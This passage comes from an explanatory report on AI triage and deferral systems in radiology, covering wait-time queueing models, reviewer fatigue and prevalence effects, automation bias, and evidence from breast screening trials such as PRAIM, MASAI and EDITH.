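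In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended the model to several diseases and devices. One simulation included large-vessel stroke, in which a clot blocks a major artery to the brain, and two kinds of bleeding, subdural and subarachnoid. One AI looked for the stroke and another for subdural bleeding. Patients with subarachnoid bleeding, for which there was no AI, waited considerably longer than they would have without the AIs, although the researchers had ranked their condition as more urgent than subdural bleeding.

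The simulation compared reading flagged scans in order of arrival with ranking them by the urgency of the suspected disease. Ranking by urgency saved more time for stroke patients but less for those with subdural bleeding. Neither method helped patients with subarachnoid bleeding unless the AI for subdural bleeding flagged them by mistake.

Flagging too many scans also defeats the purpose, since an AI that flagged every scan would leave the order unchanged. In a simpler simulation with one AI for stroke, the time saved for stroke patients peaked when the AI wrongly flagged about 20% of the stroke-free scans it checked. Beyond that point, stroke patients gained less, and the delay for patients with subdural bleeding grew from under 15 minutes to about 50. Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to check the results for several devices at once. FDA offers their software to hospitals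 and manufacturers in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, so a department can enter its own arrival rates before it buys a second or third device.

### What happened to turnaround times

There is hospital data for single devices. In the Chicago study, an AI flagged CT scans that appeared to show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The researchers compared the time from scan to first report for patients who had a clot, before and after the hospital introduced the AI:

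| Time of day | Before AI | After AI | Reduction | Reduction predicted by the queueing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min | 2.1 min |

The reduction outside working hours was small enough to be due to chance. This pattern fits the theory well, since examinations arrived faster during working hours and the queue was longer. But the study compared periods before and after the change over more than four years, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. The researchers also had to exclude about a third of the scans because their reports were recorded as earlier than the end of the scan. Even the working-hours reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 39 minutes.

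Results for brain haemorrhage vary just as much. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, one hospital's median time to detection fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* describes another study, in which the mean report time in emergency settings fell only from 75 minutes to 69. Flagging can save far more time on scans that would otherwise wait over eight hours than on emergency scans, which are already near the front of the queue. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* found this difference within a single study. Flagged scans of inpatients and outpatients were opened significantly sooner, but the improvement for emergency patients could have been due to chance.

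Waiting times also depend on how the software presents its result. At the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, pop-up alerts about possible haemorrhages didn't change the order in which scans were read and had no effect on waiting times, but moving the scans up the worklist shortened the waits (Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next*).

The same review of the radiology workflow reports that, in large-vessel stroke, the treatment team heard about a suspected clot 22 minutes sooner with AI, and the time from arrival to the start of clot removal fell by 23 minutes. The second result is stronger evidence of a benefit than a faster report, because it measures when treatment began. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of stroke trials which found that 3.9% of patients end up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment starts.

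Some reported benefits are too large for reordering to explain. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* describes a study in which report times fell by 8 minutes (from 67 to 59), while patients' stays fell by 46 minutes (from 471 to 425). Something else probably changed too, although a report that arrives 8 minutes sooner might occasionally save a patient a much longer wait elsewhere. These studies also focus on the patients the AI is meant to help. Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work measuring the delay for other patients.

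### When the queue is full

A department that lets the AI decide cases needs a plan for when its reviewers' queue is full. In the KTH model, the AI must then decide every new case, so at the busiest times it decides even the most difficult ones, which it would otherwise defer.

The queue can be full quite often. Suppose a reviewer handles 10 cases an hour and the queue holds eight, including the one being read. In a simple queueing model, the queue is full for 4% of new cases when the AI defers 8 cases an hour, 9% when it defers 9.5, and 21% during a rush of 12.

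A moving threshold can also leave every decision to the AI before the queue is full. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a reasonable AI should be right at least half the time. With the penalties used in the KTH experiments, the threshold drops below 50% once three cases are waiting, so the AI would decide every case from then on. A hospital that considers this unsafe has set the penalty for waiting too high or the penalty for an error too low.

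The alternatives depend on whether the patient can wait and whether someone can reverse a wrong decision:

| Fallback | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Call in another reader, on site or at another hospital | Urgent cases | Costs money, and other hospitals may be busy at the same time |
| Let the case wait beyond the usual limit | Routine cases, such as screening | The backlog carries over to the next day |
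| Act on the AI's answer and review it later | Errors that staff can correct within days | The patient may already have gone home or started treatment |
| Treat the case as positive and order another test | Safe, cheap follow-up tests | More false alarms, and more work for whoever does the tests |
| Make the AI's answer final | Cases where a reviewer would do little better | Errors that nobody checks |

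The hospital should choose among these for each type of case before the system goes into use, since nobody will have time to choose during a rush. It can also reserve the last few places in the queue for cases with a large expected benefit. If two of the eight places are open only to unfamiliar X-rays, a run of subtle ones can't fill the whole queue.

Cases that the AI decides only because the queue is full also need a separate label in the records. Otherwise they count as ordinary AI decisions and make the AI look less accurate than it is on the cases it was meant to decide itself. If the number of these cases rises month after month, the department needs more reviewers or a better AI, because a different threshold would only change which patients go without a review.

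## How reviewers' accuracy changes with what they are sent

The calculations so far treat a radiologist's chance of misreading a particular X-ray as fixed. In practice, that chance may depend on how many cases the radiologist has already read, how common disease is among them, how hard they are, and what the radiologist knows about the AI's answer. A cap can change all of these, so the radiologist's error rate may change whenever the hospital changes β.

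### Volume and fatigue

The largest study of workload, Hanna and colleagues' *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, covers 2.9 million examinations that radiologists read remotely for a teleradiology practice. Second readers or internal checks found 4,294 major errors (0.15%) in the practice's 2015 records. These errors occurred on average nine hours into a shift and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

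The difference in volume looks like strong evidence of fatigue, but it isn't. A busy shift offers more chances to make a mistake, even if the error rate per examination never changes. With a constant error rate, the average volume of shifts with an error would be about

mean + variance ÷ mean = 67.6 + 60.24² ÷ 67.6 ≈ 121

which is almost exactly what the study found. The timing of the errors is better evidence, because steady reading with a constant error rate would put the average error near the middle of a shift. Errors also seemed to increase with the number of consecutive days worked, but that trend could have been due to chance (P = 0.09).

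AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* describes a Dutch study of 49 errors on CT scans that has the same problem. According to Radiology Business, radiologists did 21% more work than their own daily average on days when they made an error, and the time of day had no effect. A constant error rate would produce the same 21% if the standard deviation of a radiologist's daily workload were 46% of its mean.

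Error rates per examination avoid this difficulty. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, calculated them for brain and spine scans at an American academic hospital, using 643 errors from 2014 to 2020:

| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 11–19 | 1.34 |
| 20–28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |

In a finer grouping, the rate reached 3.03 for shifts of 67 to 90 scans, 2.26 times the lowest rate. The paper reports this as "226% higher", but it is 126% higher. The rate fell to 2.07 for busier shifts, although there were few of those. The researchers chose the boundaries that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences, and they did not adjust for shift length or scan complexity. Their checks caught only a fraction of all errors.

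Other studies disagree about how much long or late shifts matter. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes ten trainees whose rate of major errors was 2% in the last two hours of long shifts and 1% earlier. Another review, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, gives rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT, but 0.15% and 0.23% for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels. In *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, radiographers' workload rose by almost half from one shift to the next without a significant change in accuracy. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected junior radiologists' emergency reports slightly less often at night than by day, but the night staff had fewer reports per hour and compulsory rest before their shifts.

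### The breast screening trial

A randomised trial of 1.2 million women in England examined fatigue among mammogram readers. If both readers go through a batch in the same order, both may be tired when they reach the last woman. If one starts from the end, every woman is more likely to have at least one alert reader.

In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomised 37,724 batches, typically of about 35 women, at 46 screening centres so that the second reader used either the same order as the first or the opposite order. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The plausible range for the effect of opposite orders ran from a decrease of 0.02 percentage points to an increase of 0.04, so the trial ruled out the 0.05-point improvement the researchers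 had hoped for.

Readers showed little fatigue over a batch of 40 cases. Individual readers detected cancer at the same rate from the first case to the fortieth, while the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. But a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for anyone to tire.

A later analysis of the same data, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), therefore looked at longer sessions of up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Sensitivity did not fall, even when the researchers counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening. The recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because readers raised fewer false alarms.

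*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, reports less reassuring results. Over the first 100 cases, readers' correct recalls fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women and their false alarms by 10 per 1,000, or one fewer cancer detected for every 50 false alarms avoided. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries become more reluctant to recall women as a session goes on, without getting worse at telling cancers from harmless shadows. Whether they miss more cancers as a result depends on how readily they recalled women to begin with.

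These readers set their own pace and breaks. Reviewers can't do that at a hospital that lets deferred cases pile up until someone has to clear them, so the English results may not apply there.

### When disease becomes less rare

People who search for something rare often miss it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

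Triage makes disease more common among the cases that humans read, and a tighter cap on those cases raises prevalence further. If 6 of 1,000 women have cancer and all 6 are among the 400 whose mammograms go to a reader, prevalence rises from 0.6% to 1.5%. With a cap of 10%, readers might see 5 of the 6 cancers in 100 mammograms, and prevalence would be 5%.

Screening readers seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that they missed cancers at 1% prevalence that readers found when half of the cases had cancer. Prevalence wasn't the only difference between the two tests, because the readers took the rare cancers for part of their ordinary work but knew that the other test was an experiment. The paper argues that motivation can't explain the result, since people should try harder for patients they believe are real.

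But in a search experiment with medical images, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices. The task may have been too easy to show an increase.

In the laboratory figures, raising prevalence from 1% to 10% cut misses by 14 percentage points. If the effect depends on the ratio between the two prevalences, the rise from 0.6% to 1.5% would cut misses by 5 or 6 points. Readers would then find about one more cancer for every 3,000 women screened, though trained readers may well respond less strongly than volunteers.

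False alarms can rise too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an attempt to make targets seem more common by adding fake ones to a simulated screening task. People found more targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. By contrast, an AI that removes healthy women raises the true prevalence among the cases reviewers see, which partly justifies a greater readiness to recall.

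### Harder cases

Deferred cases are usually harder than average, so a radiologist's accuracy on ordinary work doesn't reliably predict their accuracy on deferred cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, the radiologist is right 94.7% of the time overall. If the AI defers the 100 murky X-rays, where it is least sure, the radiologist is right on only 72% of them. If it defers the unfamiliar ones instead, the radiologist is right on 95%. The radiologist's accuracy on deferred cases therefore depends on whether the rejector picks cases that are hard for everyone or only for the AI.

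Reviewers' accuracy can drop further in practice. Guetta (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), reports on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which correct diagnoses fell to about 37% on difficult X-rays. The readers remained very confident, so a hospital can't rely on them to ask for a second opinion when they need one. The hospital should measure their accuracy on a sample of deferred cases with confirmed diagnoses.

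Difficult cases may also make fatigue worse. The English readers saw mostly normal mammograms, and 200 cases that an AI picked out as difficult could be much more tiring.

### Knowing what the AI thinks

If a hospital lets reviewers see the AI's answer, they may accept it without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias.

Suppose a reviewer adopts the AI's answer in a fraction f of deferred cases, regardless of whether it is right. With a and u again standing for the error rates of the AI and of the reviewer working alone,

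reviewer's actual error = f · a + (1 − f) · u

benefit of deferral = (1 − f) · (a − u)

For the unfamiliar X-rays, where the AI is wrong 20% of the time and the radiologist 5%, an f of 40% raises the radiologist's error rate to 11% and cuts the benefit of deferral from 15 percentage points to 9. Automation bias is especially harmful under deferral because a good rejector selects the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. But showing the AI's answer could help reviewers who can tell when to trust it.

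Reviewers may also behave differently if they know only that the AI deferred the case. They might take more care, or expect disease and raise more false alarms. An experiment therefore needs to separate the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of prevalence.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) can partly separate the effects of cancer prevalence and AI on radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists read mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. Comparing the first round with the original clinical readings shows the effect of prevalence, mixed with the effect of being in a study. Comparing the two rounds shows the effect of the AI, but at a prevalence far higher than triage would produce in screening.

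In the English trial, the software at 16 of the 46 centres hid the first reader's decision from the second. The cancer detection rate was 0.88% at both these centres and the others, and the recall rate was 4.2% at these centres and 4.1% at the others. The comparison is rough because the centres may have differed in other ways, and readers may trust a human colleague more or less than they trust an AI.

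### A system that allows for tiredness

FALCON is a deferral system that keeps track of how much work the reviewer has already done. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that reviewers warm up and then tire. After n cases in a session, the reviewer's accuracy is

w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (n / n₁)² while n is at most n₁

w_base + (w_peak − w_base) ÷ (1 + exp[k(n − n₂)]) after that

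Accuracy starts at w₀, peaks after n₁ cases and then falls towards w_base. The decline is steepest at n₂ cases, and k controls how sudden it is. For a session of 100 cases, one of the paper's example curves gives:

| Cases already reviewed | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |
| 20 | 96% |
| 38 | 85% |
| 60 | 73% |
| 80 | 70% |

Only deferred cases tire the reviewer, who doesn't recover during the session but starts the next one fresh. Each deferral therefore makes the reviewer less accurate on later cases in the same session. FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions when a deferral is worth that loss of accuracy. It uses the image and the number of cases the reviewer has already taken to choose whether the AI or the reviewer decides.

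The system has both an upper and a lower limit on deferral. To have the AI decide about 40% of cases, Zhang and colleagues require it to defer between 55% and 65%. Training maximises

accuracy − λ_u · max(0, D − 0.65) − λ_l · max(0, 0.55 − D)

where D is the average deferral rate. The penalty weights work like the one for coverage described earlier: λ_u grows during training while D is above 65%, and λ_l grows while D is below 55%. Both limits apply to the average over training sessions, so a particular day can still break them.

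FALCON did better than four other deferral methods on all four sets of images in the tests. Averaged over all levels of coverage, its accuracy was 84.1% on colon tissue, compared with 83.2% for the best rival, and 86.1% on mouse bone, compared with 84.6%. On everyday photographs, its advantage grew as the reviewers tired faster:

| Reviewer | Best rival | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.8% | 79.6% |
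| Tires normally | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Tires rapidly | 67.4% | 72.4% |

Every method in this table was trained on the fatigue pattern it was tested on. FALCON also outperformed the other methods by 2.5 to 4.6 points when tested on fatigue patterns that were not in the training data.

All of the reviewers were simulated, including those in the paper's section on "real-world human studies". They chose a wrong answer at random with a probability that depended only on how many cases they had taken, so no image was harder for them than another. For that section, the researchers took a curve from a 1997 study of mammography, in which readers' detection of cancer fell from 78% to 66% over 100 films, and applied it to simulated reviewers of colon tissue.

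The English data show no such fall in accuracy over 200 mammograms. The simulated reviewers of medical images lost 20 to 40 points, while Ivanovic and colleagues found a difference of less than 0.2 points between quiet and busy shifts. FALCON shows how to plan for severe fatigue, but hospitals have little reason to expect fatigue that severe in self-paced screening.

### Reviewers whose skill drifts

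A fixed curve can't account for a reviewer who slept badly or who recovers after lunch. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* instead gives the rejector a record of whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. A simpler version learns a separate deferral rule for each point in the day.

On chest X-rays, the combined system's AUC was 0.84 with either version and 0.79 with a method that ignored time. The researchers again simulated the radiologist. They took the pattern of decline from a study of trainees over a working week, but exaggerated it to make differences between the methods visible. They also tested the system on everyday images, using real answers from three people whose accuracy had drifted. The system's accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

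Most of the benefit came from knowing how reviewers' accuracy usually changes. In simulations based on the same three people, removing all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.4 points. A hospital where radiologists reliably become less accurate in the late afternoon could therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable, without relying on feedback about missed cancers, which arrives far too late to show how tired the radiologist was.

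Feedback helps more when a reviewer's accuracy drops unexpectedly, but a system that stops deferring to a tired reviewer gets no more answers from that person and so can't detect a recovery. The paper suggests still deferring an occasional case to the reviewer to check for one. It also warns that employers could use records of reviewers' accuracy to monitor staff.

### Too few cases

A low cap protects reviewers from overwork but may leave them out of practice. English screening readers must read at least 5,000 cases a year. The median reader in the 2016 trial read 5,640 during the study, so losing more than 11% of that work would put that reader below the minimum.

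A centre of roughly the average size in the trial might have eight readers and screen 25,000 women a year with double reading. That makes 50,000 readings a year, or 6,250 per reader. Keeping all eight readers at the minimum of 5,000 takes 40,000 readings, so an AI could remove at most 20%. If it removed half, only five readers could stay qualified. The centre would then have less cover for holidays and illness, and would struggle to return to full double reading if the AI failed.

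A minimum number of examinations may be the wrong measure after triage. At 1.5% prevalence, a reader sees 30 cancers in 2,000 mammograms, as many as in 5,000 at 0.6%, but gets less practice with normal images. *Radiologist burnout* argues that reading many normal images helps radiologists recalibrate and remember normal anatomy, and that they also need this experience to teach others.

People who read more cases don't always perform better. In a small pilot study, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, people who read up to 20 cases a week had a specificity of 74.6%, compared with 58.8% for those who read 101 to 200. The groups may have differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence against a minimum caseload. The English rule isn't evidence that someone who reads 4,000 cases a year performs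 any worse.

### How the best cap moves

Fatigue lowers the best cap because an extra review can harm the other reviews. If a workload of β adds e(β) to the error rate on every deferred case, the value of one more review falls from g, its benefit with a fresh reviewer, to

g − e(β) − β · e′(β)

where e′(β) is the rate at which the added error grows with the cap. In the X-ray example, raising the cap from 20% to 30% avoids 6 errors. If the extra work makes radiologists wrong on one more case in every hundred, 3 of those errors come back among the 300 deferred X-rays. At two in every hundred, the whole gain is gone. The gap that Ivanovic and colleagues measured between quiet and busy shifts would bring back only about half an error, though the true figure is probably higher because many errors go unnoticed.

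If misses matter most, the effect of prevalence is also a reason for a lower cap, since readers may miss fewer cancers when they see them more often. The hospital has to weigh this benefit against the cancers the AI clears by mistake and any extra false alarms. Because deferred cases are harder, the best cap is lower than the one calculated from radiologists' ordinary accuracy. If the hospital uses their accuracy on deferred cases instead, it needs no further correction.

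In the simple model above, automation bias reduces the benefit of every review by the same proportion, so it changes the best cap only if reviews have a cost. In the earlier example, where a review cost £15 and an error cost £500, the best cap was 30%. If radiologists adopt the AI's answer in 60% of deferred cases, reviewing a subtle X-ray prevents only 0.024 errors, less than the 0.03 needed to cover the cost of the review, and the best cap falls to 10%.

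Reviewers also need practice, which is a reason to send them more cases and can outweigh the reasons to send fewer. To keep all eight readers qualified, the screening centre has to give them 80% of the current readings, even if the AI would be more accurate on some of those cases.

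## Breast screening: how many readings AI removes

The English screening centre in the last example could lose at most a fifth of its readings, but some European studies have tested much larger cuts. To compare them, suppose an AI leaves a share p₁ of mammograms with one human reader and a share p₀ with none. Compared with double reading, and ignoring consensus, the cut in readings is

p₁ ÷ 2 + p₀

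If at least one person still reads every mammogram, p₀ is zero and the number of readings cannot fall by more than 50%. If a study reports a larger reduction, either the AI cleared some women without a human reader or the count left out some readings.

### Decision referral on old mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated an approach called decision referral, in which an AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 1. The AI classes mammograms below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. CoDoC chose where to defer by comparing the AI with clinicians at each score, whereas Leibig and colleagues looked for a good pair of thresholds on past cases. In their main configuration, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of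 healthy women scored below the upper one.

They then tested the system on mammograms from two German screening sites that had contributed no training data, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% versus 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% versus 93.4%. Combining the AI with radiologists gave better results than either alone, because the AI was more accurate than radiologists on the mammograms where it was confident. In the next table, the upper threshold is fixed and the lower one varies.

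| Cancers meant to score above the lower threshold | Mammograms the AI correctly clears | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

As in Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues' study, each further reduction in readings clears more cancers relative to the number of additional women cleared. If the thresholds perform as intended and 60 of every 10,000 women have cancer, the first step clears 860 more women and 0.6 more cancers, or about one cancer per 1,400 women. The last step clears one per 900.

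The 63% applies to one of the two readers. If the other still reads everything, the programme saves about 32% of its readings. If both use the system, it clears the same mammograms for both, so the saving is 63% and nobody looks at those mammograms. Leibig and colleagues propose studying that arrangement with data on interval cancers, which their own data lacked. Their data included only cancers that double reading had found, so the simulation gives no information about cancers that both readers missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI. Vara, the German company that makes the software, funded the work.

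### PRAIM: AI advice with both readers still in place

Vara's software then went into everyday use at 12 German sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of that use covering 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the AI removed no readings.

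Radiologists could choose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram. If they did, they saw a "normal" tag on the mammograms that the AI rated least suspicious. For the most suspicious ones, the radiologist first read the mammogram without help. If they saw nothing wrong, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Showing the AI's finding only after the first judgement is a sensible way to limit automation bias, although the "normal" tag has no such protection.

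With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The safety net showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts shown.

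More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cancers would never have harmed anyone. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

The main weakness is that radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose their software. Some read the normal-tagged mammograms with the AI and then switched to another program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and reweight the data by the pair of readers and the AI's tag. This changed the results substantially. Before reweighting, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, which made AI look clearly worse. Several checks supported the adjusted figures, including a placebo intervention that correctly showed almost no effect, but a randomised trial would not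 depend on such a large correction.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms the AI tagged as normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group had a "normal" tag.

That number may be too low, because the radiologists who could have found more of these cancers had often seen the AI's "normal" tag. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among the mammograms that the AI would have tagged as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. In the AI group, they found 0.13 per 1,000. Automation bias would produce such a gap, but chance or the way radiologists chose their software could also explain it. Data on interval cancers should help settle the question, but the study did not yet have them.

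Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a tag and 99 seconds on those that set off the safety net. The software could not time readings in the control group, so it is unclear whether the tag made anyone faster. Normal-looking mammograms may be quick to read even without the tag. Reading times averaged 39 seconds for mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds for all others, so the 59% of mammograms tagged normal took up about 46% of the reading time in the AI group.

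### Cuts of a third or more

Programmes in which one person reads most mammograms save more readings than PRAIM did. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* describes a study of screening in the Capital Region of Denmark, where AI reduced the need for double reading. Radiologists had about a third less reading to do, found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

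In France, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first one considers normal or benign. Murphy's *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* reports on a 2026 retrospective study of 55,589 such mammograms from 42,419 women. The AI classed 76.6% of them as low risk, and the researchers suggest that these could go without a second reading. The first radiologist would still read every mammogram, so total readings would fall by only about 38%.

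Murphy attributes 183 additional recalls to the AI, but the second radiologists probably made them during ordinary screening. Twelve of the recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, and Murphy reports that one of these cancers was in the low-risk group. An AI would be unlikely to recall a woman it had just classed as low risk. The study design on MedPath, which lists clinical trials, also fits this explanation, because the study included only mammograms with a normal or benign first result and a second interpretation on file.

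If so, the second radiologists found 11 cancers in about 13,000 higher-risk mammograms and only one in about 42,600 low-risk ones. A second reading was therefore about 36 times as likely to find a cancer in the higher-risk group. This is a good argument for the triage rule, but it rests on only 12 cancers found by second readings. The rule would miss one of them, and with so few cases the true proportion missed could be below 1% or above a third.

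A Dutch simulation reached the same 38% in a riskier way. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the researchers used 41,469 mammograms from 2003 to 2018 and let the AI decide whether to recall the patient whenever it was confident. Two radiologists read the rest. According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI was confident about 38% of the mammograms, which no radiologist would then read. Healthcare in Europe also shows a mammogram in which radiologists had found a ductal carcinoma in situ but the AI was confident that no recall was needed. In France, a first reader has already looked for a cancer before a second reader can miss it, but in the Dutch design nobody would have checked the AI's confident mistakes.

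### MASAI: one reader for most women

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, the same range that Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues used. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

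Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI cut readings by 44%. By the formula above, about 12% of the women had two readers. Radiologists in the AI group also found 29% more cancers.

A programme that removes a reader might miss more cancers, and interval cancers are the best test of that. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (82 cancers against 93) in the two years after screening. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18.

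The researchers had planned to call the AI strategy non-inferior if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. The top of the range is an 18% increase, so the strategy narrowly passed. The result makes a large increase unlikely, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers were found afterwards in the AI group. AI may have found many of the others one screening round earlier, and some might never have caused symptoms. Finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity as the trial measured it, so the rise of nearly seven points probably overstates the benefit to women.

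The types of interval cancer are more encouraging. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the control group (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than about two centimetres or had spread further (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, not as formal tests.

Eisemann and colleagues cite earlier MASAI results in which recalls rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.2%. They criticise MASAI and two other prospective studies for covering too little variety in sites, scanners and radiologists. MASAI also tested the triage and the marks on the images together, so their separate effects are unknown. A programme that adopted the triage without the marks might save as many readings but find fewer cancers. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported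 screening.

### EDITH: testing both ways to remove a reader

England's EDITH trial should provide some of the variety that MASAI lacked. It will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Recruitment started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* ["UK launches large AI-assisted breast screening trial"], 2026). About 30 centres will take part. The trial will include five AI systems, according to BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*.

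The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes how it will work. Each centre uses one AI system, which the researchers assign at random. They also randomise clinic days, so that all the women who attend on a given day fall under one of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Human readers per woman | Who goes to arbitration |
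|---|---|---|
| Standard screening | Two | Women about whom the readers disagree |
| AI as second reader | One | Women about whom the reader and the AI disagree |
| AI triage | One if the AI score is low, two if it is high | Women about whom there is disagreement, and all those with very high scores |

In arbitration, a third expert or a panel makes the final decision. At least one person reads every mammogram, so AI can cut readings by at most 50%, and arbitration will reduce that saving. For example, if the AI's flags send an extra 8% of women to a single arbitrator, replacing the second reader saves 46% of readings. The researchers will therefore count arbitrations and recalls as well as readings. They will also record how readers behave, because readers in the triage arm know the AI's decision when they look at the images.

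Some evidence already supports replacing the second reader with AI. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which Eisemann and colleagues cite, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

EDITH's standard is at least one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, about the increase in MASAI, with no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. The rise in recalls in the earlier MASAI results was at that limit.

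In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The timetable supports that warning. Recruitment began more than six months after the date in the registry and is due to continue until November 2028. The researchers plan to follow women for three years to count interval cancers, so full results cannot arrive before late 2031. Until then, every centre in the trial has to keep enough readers for its standard screening days.

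### When nobody reads the low-risk mammograms

To save more than half the readings, a programme has to let the AI clear some women without a human reader. A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain, tested this in the AITIC trial, published as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). The trial included 31,301 women, some screened with ordinary mammograms and others with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a set of thin slices.

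The team applied two strategies to every woman's images. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI cleared examinations it classed as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%.

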